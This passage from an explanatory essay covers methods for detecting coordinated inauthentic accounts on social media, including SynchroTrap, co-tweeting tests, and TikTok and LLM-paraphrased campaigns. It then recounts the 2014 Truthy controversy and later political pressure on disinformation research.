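The result is a coordination network. Two accounts joined by an edge may never have interacted, whereas an arrow in Truthy's diffusion networks meant that one account had passed a message to the other.

The Jaccard coefficient, which Lee and colleagues had used on phrases, can also compare accounts. If two accounts each post ten links and eight are the same, they have posted 12 different links between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If only one link is the same, the total is 19 and their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the edge between the two accounts in the first case and remove it in the second.

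Jaccard treats all links alike, although two strangers are far more likely to share the day's main headline than an obscure blog post. Many researchers therefore use TF-IDF, a scheme that gives rare items more weight. In a common version, the weight of an item is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 has a weight of 0.7 and a link shared by ten has a weight of 6.9. The researchers then compare accounts by cosine similarity, which here also runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two accounts have one obscure link in common, and the other nine links that each shared were popular ones. Their cosine similarity is

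6.9² / (6.9² + 9 × 0.7²) = 0.92

The same pair scored 0.05 with Jaccard, so whether two accounts look coordinated can depend on the choice of measure as well as the threshold.

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of trace:

| Trace | Subject | Minimum activity | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names passed between accounts | Various | 10 log entries | All |
| Matching images | Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% |
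| Same sequence of hashtags in a day | 2018 US midterms | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags a day | All |
| Same retweets | Syria's White Helmets, a rescue organisation | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% |
| Tweets in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Top 0.5% |

The method needs no labelled examples, so it can find campaigns unlike any earlier ones. It also finds accounts that bot detectors miss. The researchers could check bot scores in three of the five cases, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

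### SynchroTrap at Facebook

Facebook had been using a system of this kind, called SynchroTrap, on its own site and Instagram for some time. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. SynchroTrap targeted general abuse, such as fake likes and spam photos, rather than political campaigns.

SynchroTrap's design was based on the constraints attackers face. They control a limited number of machines, and their customers set deadlines, such as a certain number of likes within a certain number of days. Their accounts therefore tend to act on the same target, or from the same IP address, at about the same time. SynchroTrap recorded each action as a user, a time and an "object", which could be a target or an address. Two users' actions matched if they involved the same object and fell within a set period, such as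 an hour. The system calculated the Jaccard similarity between users' actions over a week, removed links between users with low similarity, and looked for clusters of users who were still connected. Comparing only actions with the same object made the computation manageable on a site with more than 600 million daily users.

The results for August 2013 were:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
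|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's security staff measured SynchroTrap's precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts it flagged. Facebook's other systems already covered page likes, Instagram follows and logins, but they had missed 87 per cent of the accounts that SynchroTrap found through these activities. Nobody could measure SynchroTrap's recall, because the total number of malicious accounts was unknown.

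The high precision depended partly on ignoring small groups. Facebook's staff had noticed that almost every account in a cluster of more than 200 was malicious, so they set the cut-off at 200. The nine accounts in the Coakley case and the roughly ten that attacked Chris Coons would have fallen far below it.

"Malicious" did not always mean fake, either. Of the inspected accounts that had installed rogue apps, 64 per cent were under attackers' control because of malware or because someone had tricked the owners. (All the published shares are multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small.)

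Cao and colleagues also tried to prove that attackers could not escape by adding accounts and spreading out their actions. SynchroTrap would catch an account if another account was active in all the same hours, so no account's schedule can include all the hours of another's. If a week had four time slots, at most six such schedules would exist, but with 168 hours the same formula allows about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts per target. The proof therefore sets no practical limit, and the deadline set by the attacker's customer is probably a better safeguard.

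### South Korea's intelligence service

Outside researchers rarely learn who ran an account, but a South Korean court case identified Twitter accounts that the country's intelligence service had used to try to influence the 2012 election. The account names came from agents' laptops. Keller and colleagues took the names from court documents and used them as ground truth. Unlike the labels from Truthy's reviewers, these labels did not depend on how the accounts behaved.

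A follow-up paper, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022), explains the traces with principal–agent theory, which deals with people who hire others to act for them. A campaign organiser wants the accounts to look like a crowd of real citizens, but the hired agents don't necessarily care about the cause, and the organiser can't easily see how hard they are working. Many therefore save effort by pasting the same text into several accounts or using software that posts from all of them at once. They also tend to work office hours, while ordinary users are more active in the evening. Grassroots supporters are more likely to pick up a message from friends and vary it, so it spreads over a longer time and in different words.

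The researchers tested three signs of coordination:

- **Co-tweeting:** two accounts post the same text within a minute of each other.
- **Co-retweeting:** two accounts retweet the same message within a minute of each other, and do so at least ten times.
- **Retweeting:** one account in the group retweets another.

They dropped retweeting because it produced the most false positives. Anyone can decide independently to pass on an interesting tweet. They counted an account as detected if it had at least one edge in the co-tweeting or co-retweeting network.

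### Tests on campaigns from many countries

Between October 2018 and February 2021, Twitter published the tweets of accounts that it had linked to covert campaigns. Adding the South Korean case gave Schoch and colleagues 46 campaigns, 33 of which had produced at least 50,000 tweets. Their method detected an average of 74 per cent of the accounts in those 33 campaigns.

A search for accounts that acted together found more than 80 per cent of the accounts in the US campaign of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary users. Some of the agency's accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, so sorting them by opinion would have split the campaign in two, but all of these accounts belonged to one large connected network.

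For comparison, the researchers chose ordinary users from the targeted country who were as active as the campaign's accounts and, in a stricter version, had used the same hashtags. A random sample of Twitter users would have made the test too easy, because people who live in different countries and seldom tweet are unlikely to match. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues for similar comparisons with "active-benign" users and warns that random samples inflate the scores of bot detectors.

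Even this comparison probably understates the false positives. Twitter's data contained whole campaigns, while the ordinary users were a small random sample of a large population. Suppose 50 members of a fan club always post together, and researchers sample one user in a hundred. The sample will usually include at most one member, who will have nobody to match. Even without such groups, each user is more likely to match somebody by coincidence in a larger population, because there are more accounts to match. If 1 per cent of ordinary users match somebody in a sample, nearly 10 per cent would do so in a population ten times as large.

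Precision would also fall as campaign accounts became rarer. At the published error rates, about 45 per cent of flagged accounts would belong to a campaign if one account in a hundred did, but only 7 per cent if one in a thousand did. Checking cluster size should help, since the campaigns formed large connected groups and the ordinary users formed small ones or none.

Another reason the method's recall is uncertain is that Twitter kept its detection methods secret and may have found some of the campaigns by looking for the same patterns. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the South Korean accounts as a safeguard, because those accounts' names came from laptops rather than from Twitter's detection. That is a good safeguard for one campaign, but it can't show how many campaigns, coordinated or not, Twitter missed.

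Not all state campaigns coordinated quickly. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared when accounts shared the same links. Chinese and Iranian campaigns that Twitter identified in 2019 showed little or no coordination at short intervals, but later campaigns from both countries did coordinate at short intervals. A one-minute window may therefore work for a campaign from one year but miss a campaign from another.

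### Coordinated but not deceptive

On 22 October 2018, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found by comparing hashtags contained 404 accounts. They had suggested that larger groups were more suspicious, because many people are unlikely to post the same sequence of hashtags by chance. These accounts posted matching hashtags because they were using an activist app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted to President Trump on their behalf whenever someone died from gun violence.

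The researchers warned that their method does not show the intent behind coordination or whether it is authentic. They also defined precision as the share of flagged accounts that were coordinated, so flagging the app's users would count as correct. This score therefore does not measure the share of flagged accounts that deceived anyone. Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin likewise caution that repeatedly sharing similar content at the same time does not prove manipulative intent.

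Fans can meet the test without any organiser. The table shows how many times a singer would have to post, on average, before two fans who retweet every post reached the ten matches that co-retweeting requires.

| When each fan retweets | One-minute window | Eight-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| At a random moment in the first five minutes | 28 posts | 10 posts |
| At a random moment in the first 24 hours | About 7,200 posts | 18 posts |

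With a one-minute window, only the pair of fans who have switched on notifications looks coordinated, while with an eight-hour window both pairs do. Neither window shows whether the fans are real. Schoch and colleagues preferred one minute but considered anything below eight hours reasonable, because agents often receive instructions daily.

Party volunteers who post prewritten tweets, like the ones Patriot Action offered in 2010, would be even easier to flag, since a single co-tweet is enough. If 100 volunteers each paste the same sentence at a random time during a four-hour evening, more than half will post it within a minute of somebody else. After five such sentences, about 98 per cent will have done so at least once.

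Schoch and colleagues did test one grassroots campaign, in which Germans used the hashtag #allesindenArm to encourage vaccination against COVID-19. Its participants showed no more coordination than the random samples. But they were posting personal messages, and a test for identical text is least likely to flag a campaign whose supporters write their own words. Vargas and colleagues had used members of the US Congress and the British Parliament for comparison. Schoch and colleagues objected that politicians' accounts don't behave like those of ordinary citizens because staff often run them. Legislators are therefore a poor substitute for the public, but they are useful for testing whether a detector mistakes open teamwork for deception.

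Evidence about identity can help distinguish deceptive groups from sincere ones. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that took the name @GullyMN49 within five days, and a group of six that shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Some of the six kept changing sides and appeared to be raising money from both. People have many sincere reasons to retweet the same message, but it is hard to think of a sincere reason for this behavior.

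Many campaigns also include both orchestrated accounts and sincere participants. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* describes how such operations draw on genuine online crowds, and *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state. A cluster may therefore include both paid accounts and people who believe what they post. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) says it is essential to separate intentional coordination from collective behaviour that emerges by itself, but a similarity score alone can't distinguish the two.

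### Thresholds that always find something

In three of their five cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of the strongest edges. This method can leave many edges even if all the accounts are independent. For example, 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every pair has something in common, keeping the top 0.5 per cent leaves about 2,500 edges. The Spanish election study that classed the top 5 per cent of Botometer scores as bots has the same flaw.

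For future work, Pacheco and colleagues proposed a better approach, which is to randomly shuffle which accounts shared which items many times and see how often a given similarity arises by chance. The number of edges could then fall to zero when there is nothing to find. However, this would rule out only chance as an explanation, and the similarity among the Backfire Trump users would easily exceed what chance produces.

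### Coordination on video platforms

Coordinated accounts are harder to detect on TikTok, because users rarely repost one another's videos and most of the content is images and sound. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to 793,000 videos about the US presidential election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024.

Comparing hashtags worked well. The researchers kept the top 2 per cent of accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with strong edges to other central accounts. In August this left 68 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags. Their usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, and they posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. More than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices, which fell into nine types.

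Shared web addresses led to another group, which promoted a film about a different candidate and grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September. Synchronised posting revealed more accounts in that group, along with others that had no obvious political aim. One set sold merchandise for both parties, and another copied financial videos.

Several other signals failed:

- Transcripts of speech linked far too many accounts, because people reuse the same clips of rallies and news.
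- Comments on the same video resembled one another because their authors were reacting to the same thing.
- Duets and stitches, which combine a user's video with someone else's, mostly showed people arguing with politicians and their supporters.
- Replies picked out a cluster of committed partisans, whom the researchers judged to be organic because they shared neither timing, wording nor profile details.

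Software had put the partisans in a cluster, and only further checks cleared them. The researchers had no outside labels, so they based all their verdicts on such checks.

The 68 accounts from August were almost certainly coordinated, but it is less clear how far they deceived viewers. Their usernames and a "Team" watermark with the candidate's name openly showed whom they supported, but viewers could not tell whether 68 people or one office ran them. In September, the top 2 per cent again contained 68 accounts, but these used a different format, with political footage on one half of the screen and scenes such as chocolate-making on the other. Luceri and colleagues admit that newly active campaigns in September obscured the patterns they had found in August. With a percentile threshold, a campaign can disappear from the results because another has become more conspicuous, even if its behaviour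 has not changed.

*Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a later case, 47 YouTube channels with AI-generated presenters that the German research organisation CeMAS investigated. Their videos had millions of views and gave the impression that many experts had independently reached similar political conclusions. *KI-Kommentare täuschten Zustimmung vor* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a commercial network of more than a thousand Instagram accounts that used automated comments to simulate approval. The TikTok results suggest that the wording of comments would be a poor way to find such a network.

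### When every message is worded differently

Agents used to copy text because rewriting it took effort. They can now have a language model write a different version for each account with almost no effort, which removes the matching text that co-tweeting detection mainly relies on. Readers are unlikely to notice that the posts are AI-generated. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people tried to tell AI-generated posts about a 2024 US presidential debate from real ones. They were right in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, little better than guessing.

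*TeleTwin* (2026) measured what happens to the older signals when language models write the campaigns. The researchers inserted such campaigns into a simulation of Telegram discussions.

| Signal | Works when | AUC when the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy and paste | 0.36–0.53 if each channel paraphrases |
| Close timing | Channels post within minutes | 0.42–0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
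| Overlapping phrases | Wording is similar | 0.86–0.93 with paraphrase, if the story contains distinctive names |
| Similar meaning | Channels post often | High with paraphrase, but worse for slow campaigns |

An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing. Ordinary Telegram channels presumably repeat one another's text often, so campaign channels that never do so look unusually independent. Overlapping phrases were less useful when the story had no distinctive names (0.74 to 0.80) or the campaign had only five channels (0.63).

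Comparing the meaning of posts was the most robust approach. It found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian as easily as campaigns in a single language. But people who share a political opinion also say similar things, and *TeleTwin* warns that a detector sensitive enough to catch quiet campaigns would disproportionately flag particular political communities.

Other signals don't depend on wording. A retweet contains no new text to vary, so co-retweeting should remain detectable when operators paraphrase their messages. Links and hashtags often stay the same too, because operators usually want to send readers to a particular page or reach a particular audience. Pacheco and colleagues chose hashtag sequences for this reason, and detected the Backfire Trump accounts even though the app paraphrased its messages. Operators can disguise these signals as well. One TikTok group rearranged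 its hashtags, which software could counter by ignoring their order. The accounts promoting the film used slightly different web addresses for the same page, much as the Coons bots had.

Another method is to look for machine-written text and then check whether it comes in bursts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, *PLOS ONE*) describes this approach. The researchers planted GPT-generated messages in real social media streams and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to classify text, performed best. They then grouped its results by time, user and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the planted "micro-campaigns".

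Grouping tweets can make up for a mediocre detector. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of machine-written tweets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 human tweets on a topic, it would flag about 50. If a campaign added 100 machine-written tweets, it would flag about 130. Such a jump would almost never happen by chance, although humans would have written more than a third of the flagged tweets.

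Planting messages also solves the labelling problem, since the researchers know which ones they wrote. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, by Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues, had proposed artificial campaigns because platforms' data-sharing rules left researchers without common test sets. But an artificial campaign behaves as its designers expect, and real operators may use other models or instructions. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) notes that detectors of AI-written text can lose accuracy when the language, model, prompt or paraphrasing method changes.

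Grimme also applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody had planted these messages, so there were no known authors to check the results against. Real supporters may have used chatbots to polish their posts after the same debate, which would produce a burst of machine-written text on one topic without central direction.

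## The dispute over who may judge political speech

Astroturfing detectors label some people's political messages as deceptive, and taxpayers partly funded Truthy. Few people objected for nearly four years. In 2014, conservative journalists and politicians accused the Indiana team of using public money to suppress conservative speech.

### How the 2014 controversy unfolded

On 25 August, the Washington Free Beacon published Elizabeth Harrington's *Feds Creating Database to Track 'Hate Speech' on Twitter*, which reported that the government was spending nearly $1 million to track "misinformation" and hate speech. Her main evidence was the public summary of a 2011 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities. She added that Menczer's personal web page linked to progressive groups such as MoveOn and Barack Obama's Organizing for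 Action.

Fox News covered the story the next day. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How misinformation goes viral* (2014), two Fox programmes reached an estimated 3.5 million viewers that week, and people shared the online versions about 31,000 times on Twitter and Facebook. Menczer's team, which studied how such stories spread, planned to analyse this one.

A second wave began on 17 October, when the Washington Post published an article by Ajit Pai, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Physics Today's *Media furor confronts NSF-funded study of social-media dynamics* (2014) quotes it at length. Pai argued that the government had no business setting up "an arbiter of what is false, misleading or a political smear". Earlier that year he had made a similar argument against an FCC study of how newsrooms chose their stories, and the agency had dropped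 it.

Within days Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, announced an investigation. He said in a statement that the NSF was "out of touch and out of control" (House Science Committee, 2014). On 10 November he wrote to the agency's director to demand the grant application and every email, note and text message about Truthy since 2011.

Smith was already in a wider fight with the NSF. Lucibella reported in the American Physical Society's newspaper that Smith had been requesting confidential peer reviews since April 2013, eventually for about 60 grants. The NSF let his staff read copies, with the reviewers' names removed, at its headquarters. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, warned him in September 2014 that he risked "a textbook example of political judgment trumping expert judgment", according to FedScoop (2014). Smith answered such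 criticism by saying that taxpayers were entitled to know how researchers spent their money.

Five computing societies defended the project in a letter of 4 November, which the Computing Research Association's *Computing Community Weighs in on “Truthy” Controversy* (2014) reprints. They asked Smith to consult experts instead of relying on media accounts. Johnson and another Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, sent him their own reply on 25 November.

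The inquiry seems to have ended without any published findings about Truthy. AIP's *Controversy Over NSF Grants Continues* (2014) quotes Smith's estimate from August that the wider review was only 5 per cent complete and would take at least another year. Gonzalez (2014), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had urged Congress to cancel the rest of the grant in *Congress Must Stop Yet Another Attempt to Muffle Free Speech*, but there is no sign that it did. A copy of the award record on Grantome (2011), a database of research grants, lists a grant of $919,917 with an end date of 30 June 2016. The Free Beacon had reported the same amount but an end date one year earlier, so the team probably got more time to spend the same money.

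### What Truthy judged

Critics argued that Truthy labelled political speech as deceptive, that the government paid for the project, that people lost their accounts because of it, and that the published examples were mostly conservative.

The best evidence for the first part came from the researchers' own descriptions. In the grant summary, they promised a public web service that could "detect hate speech and subversive propaganda" and limit the spread of false and misleading ideas. Truthy's website listed its targets as "political smears, astroturfing, misinformation, and other social pollution". In the abstracts of their two main papers, Ratkiewicz and colleagues presented the system as a way to detect political misinformation.

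In *The Truth about Truthy*, Indiana University denied that the project had ever been "a way to define 'misinformation'" or "a database tracking hate speech". This accurately described how the system worked. Reviewers were instructed to assess how accounts behaved, not whether a claim was true, hateful or subversive, or which party it helped, and none of the classifier's 31 features was designed to recognise hate speech. Smith and Pai were therefore quoting a real ambition that the software could not fulfil. The researchers had oversold their work when applying for funding, then described it more modestly when they came under attack.

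Smith's claim that the project had "proposed to develop standards for online political speech" went beyond the public record. He made it in a letter quoted in the House Science Committee's *Smith Reviews NSF-Funded Project Targeting Conservative Political Speech* (2014). The grant summary does not mention standards. The full proposal might, but Smith was asking for it in the same letter.

Some of the replies also understated the role of human judgment. The university wrote that software processed the posts "without human intervention or judgment", and the computing societies wrote that the work "simply visualizes" how public information flows. But Truthy's classifier had learned from labels assigned by the researchers and a few volunteers, who had to decide whether accounts "appeared" to be fake. The defence that Truthy judged only how messages spread answers the charge that it policed the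 truth, but not the charge that it judged whether people were sincere. Real voters may resent being called fake more than being called wrong.

Menczer also told the Columbia Journalism Review, "We don't have a database." The Washington Free Beacon later pointed out, correctly, that his team had described 600,000 tweets "actually entered in our database". Menczer presumably meant that the team had no database of hate speech or of individuals, which is closer to what the university denied.

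He and his colleague Alessandro Flammini gave a fuller defence to the political scientist Henry Farrell in a Washington Post interview, now on Good Authority. They said they analysed millions of public tweets in aggregate, as an economist might analyse transactions, and did not monitor individuals. That was a fair description of their research on protests in Turkey and the Occupy Wall Street movement. But the 2010 study had named particular accounts and described their behaviour, and BotOrNot had been scoring individual accounts since May 2014. The team also told Lucibella that an ethics board had vetted its projects, "so we don't monitor users without their consent". An ethics board's approval does not mean that users consented, and the better argument was that anyone could read the tweets.

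### Which grant paid for it

The grant under investigation began on 1 July 2011, eight months after the midterms, so it could not have paid for the four published examples, all from 2010, or for the website's launch. Ratkiewicz and colleagues credited an earlier NSF grant, the Lilly Foundation and their own university with supporting that work. The critics were right that federal money had supported it, but that money came from the earlier grant, not the one Smith was investigating.

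The 2011 grant did pay for the project to continue. In a BioSpace press release about the award, the researchers promised a service much like the previous year's political website and repeated the words about subversive propaganda. But most of the grant summary is about why some ideas spread widely while others are quickly forgotten.

Gonzalez argued that a federal project to limit "subversive propaganda" would seem to violate the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. But paying academics to study public tweets does not stop anyone from tweeting. Menczer and Flammini told Farrell that they "completely agree" with Pai that the government should not be an arbiter of truth.

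A more serious worry is that the government could influence speech without ordering anything, by paying for a tool that labels some speakers as fake. A private company could then remove them. The strength of this objection depends on what happened to the accounts.

### Who suspended the accounts

Only Twitter could suspend accounts, but the Free Beacon reported that Truthy "was able to suspend" the account of C. Steven Tucker, the health insurance broker behind the two #ampat accounts. Cameron argued in *Rep. Lamar Smith insists study of Internet memes is a liberal conspiracy* that Twitter had suspended the accounts because they broke its rules. The passages about Tucker that the Free Beacon quoted from a 2012 book chapter by Menczer describe his tweeting but do not mention a suspension.

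The researchers had nevertheless taken some credit for account suspensions. According to the same chapter, the project identified several truthy memes, "resulting in many of the accounts involved being suspended by Twitter". In their 2011 paper, Ratkiewicz and colleagues had called "early identification and termination" of astroturf accounts critical. The university was right that Truthy was not "a mechanism to terminate any social media accounts", but Truthy's developers wanted Twitter to terminate astroturf accounts. Twitter decided which accounts to suspend, probably with some prompting from the researchers' work or the press coverage of it.

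Smith described the suspensions as "effectively muzzling" political speech. There is good evidence that the accounts were deceptive in at least the campaign against Chris Coons. Cameron quotes Menczer as saying that the administrator of the website behind that campaign admitted the astroturfing to a reporter. This is better evidence of astroturfing than anything the software measured. If Twitter closes nine of one person's ten accounts, that person can still speak but can no longer pose as many people. Closing all ten also silences a real citizen, and the researchers did not report which happened.

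### Whether Truthy singled out conservatives

The Free Beacon noted that Menczer's chapter described no suspensions of liberal accounts, and all four of the team's published examples had favoured Republicans. Two of the four came from the same pair of accounts, so there were only three separate cases. If astroturfing were equally common on both sides, all three would favour the same party one time in four. At least one case began with a tip from a user, so the selection partly reflects who complained.

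Smith wrote that Truthy had targeted commentary associated with words such as "Tea Party", "GOP" and "conservative". He did not mention that the keyword list covered every federal candidate and hashtags from both sides.

Collecting tweets evenly does not guarantee that reviewers will label them evenly. To check for bias, one would have to know how many of the 366 labelled memes came from each side. Suppose that 40 of the 61 truthy memes were conservative and 21 were liberal:

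| Conservative memes among the 366 | Conservative memes labelled truthy | Liberal memes labelled truthy |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 17% | 17% |
| 183 | 22% | 11% |

In the first case, the reviewers would have treated both sides alike. In the second, they would have labelled conservative memes truthy about twice as often, either because they were biased or because conservatives did more astroturfing. The team published no party breakdown, so its papers support neither the accusation nor the denial. It put the labelled memes online, where either side could have counted them, but nobody seems to have published a count.

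The university also argued that its algorithms were "entirely oblivious" to partisanship. Software that ignores party can still make more mistakes about one party than the other. Gonzalez objected to a 2012 paper in which the Indiana group described "a highly-active, densely-interconnected constituency of right-leaning users". He took this as a sign of hostility, although the phrase could equally describe successful organising. But the finding points to a possible bias. The reviewers treated it as suspicious if accounts interacted only with others who spread the same meme, which sincere members of a close-knit community are more likely to do. Truthy could therefore have wrongly flagged conservative memes more often than others without anyone intending it. In the test without resampling, the classifier wrongly flagged only 11 legitimate memes, too few to show a difference between the parties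 unless it was very large.

Menczer's support for progressive groups was a good reason to recruit reviewers from both parties, or to hide the text of the messages from reviewers while they judged the accounts. Ratkiewicz and colleagues mention neither precaution. Menczer's support for these groups does not show, however, that the labels were wrong.

The team made checking harder when it took down the site's political pages soon after Pai's article. Gonzalez wrote that they disappeared within 48 hours, but his footnotes show that he opened one on 20 October, three days after the article appeared online. In November the university said the team had merged the project's two websites because they were confusing people.

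### Permission to see the data

Truthy depended on Twitter's willingness to give approved researchers a large sample of tweets. After Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, the group behind Truthy had to turn Botometer into an archive. Outsiders could no longer afford to monitor the platform as they had in 2010, although neither Congress nor a court had ruled against this kind of research.

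The European Union has tried to make access a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request non-public data. In principle, this could include the login and registration records that helped Thomas and colleagues identify the bots in the Russian flood. But the research must concern risks within the EU, so a group studying a US midterm election could not rely on the law unless it showed a European connection.

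### Pressure on researchers and their funding

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, depended on similar cooperation from platforms. DiResta (2026), who worked there and has an obvious interest in defending it, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and networks that platforms had removed. Twitter and other companies could see login patterns and devices, while the Stanford researchers could follow a campaign across platforms and publish what they found. One of their investigations exposed covert accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

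The observatory also helped start the Election Integrity Partnership, which reported false claims about voting to platforms. Republicans accused the partnership of helping the government censor conservatives. House Republicans subpoenaed researchers' documents, and in an interim report their staff called disinformation research "a political ruse", according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*. Smith had made a similar complaint about Truthy, but this charge covered the whole field of disinformation research.

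The government's role was also more direct than in 2014. DiResta writes that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to the 2020 election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent. By her account, the center didn't ask for anyone's removal in any of the tips. If so, the platforms still made the decisions, as Twitter had with Truthy's cases. But an official who passes on a tip about particular posts is closer to those decisions than an agency that funds a university study.

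In 2024 Stanford did not renew the contracts of DiResta and many of her colleagues. AFP (2024) mentions reports that the university was dismantling the group under political pressure. Stanford denied this and said the founding grants were running out. Both explanations may be partly true, since lawsuits and congressional inquiries had cost the university millions of dollars and may have discouraged donors. A federal court dismissed one of the lawsuits in July 2026, two years after most of the staff had left.

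In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many research grants on misinformation. Indicator, a publication about online deception, confirmed that the National Science Foundation had ended at least 25 of them, worth $24.5 million in total. Researchers had already spent most of this money, leaving about $7.5 million for the agency to take back. Only a fifth of the researchers Indicator contacted had replied, so it estimated the field's total loss at around $30 million. That may be too high, because people who had lost a grant had more reason to reply. According to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), the National Institutes of Health also cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation.

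Saving money is unlikely to have been the main reason. The NSF had a budget of $9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to The New York Times (2025), and even $30 million is a third of 1 per cent of that. Some of the research also had little to do with policing speech. In *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, a post on Don Moynihan's Substack, someone who oversaw the agency's review of such grants cites, among other examples, a study of how farmers and foresters respond to scientific information and a museum's effort to put its collections online.

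Menczer still received some federal support. A National Science Foundation record shows a new $700,000 award to him for *A Simulation Infrastructure to Model Dynamic Information Flow through Human Networks* (2025), beginning in June 2025. Researchers can use simulations to compare ways of responding to manipulation, but not to identify who is running a campaign on X today.

### X's removal of a China-linked network

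In late August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. DiResta calls this the company's first public takedown in years. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy. They complained about electricity prices and strain on the power grid, and accused data-centre companies of profiting at consumers' expense.

Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, welcomed the announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". She had recently accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" in the 2020 election. DiResta replied that this was not a shift, because Twitter and the Stanford observatory had exposed foreign networks the same way for years.

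One can consistently support removing foreign bots and oppose a government role in judging what Americans post. In practice, it is hard to remove the bots without also judging Americans' posts, because investigators have to examine accounts before they know whether a foreign operator or a local citizen runs them, and foreign operators often promote opinions that many citizens sincerely hold. The 200 accounts do not show that opposition to data centres was artificial, just as Truthy's examples did not show that support for Republicans was.

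The size of the network does not show that it influenced anyone either. DiResta gives the example of six networks that Twitter had linked to China and Iran. Twitter shared data on them in October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. The networks had targeted the US midterms with 705,864 tweets, of which 84 per cent received no likes. The Stanford observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis within a week. They could measure the networks' reach and discuss the limits of Twitter's attribution because they had the tweets. Outsiders would need the same kind of data to check X's claims about who ran the 200,000 accounts and whether anyone had paid attention to them.
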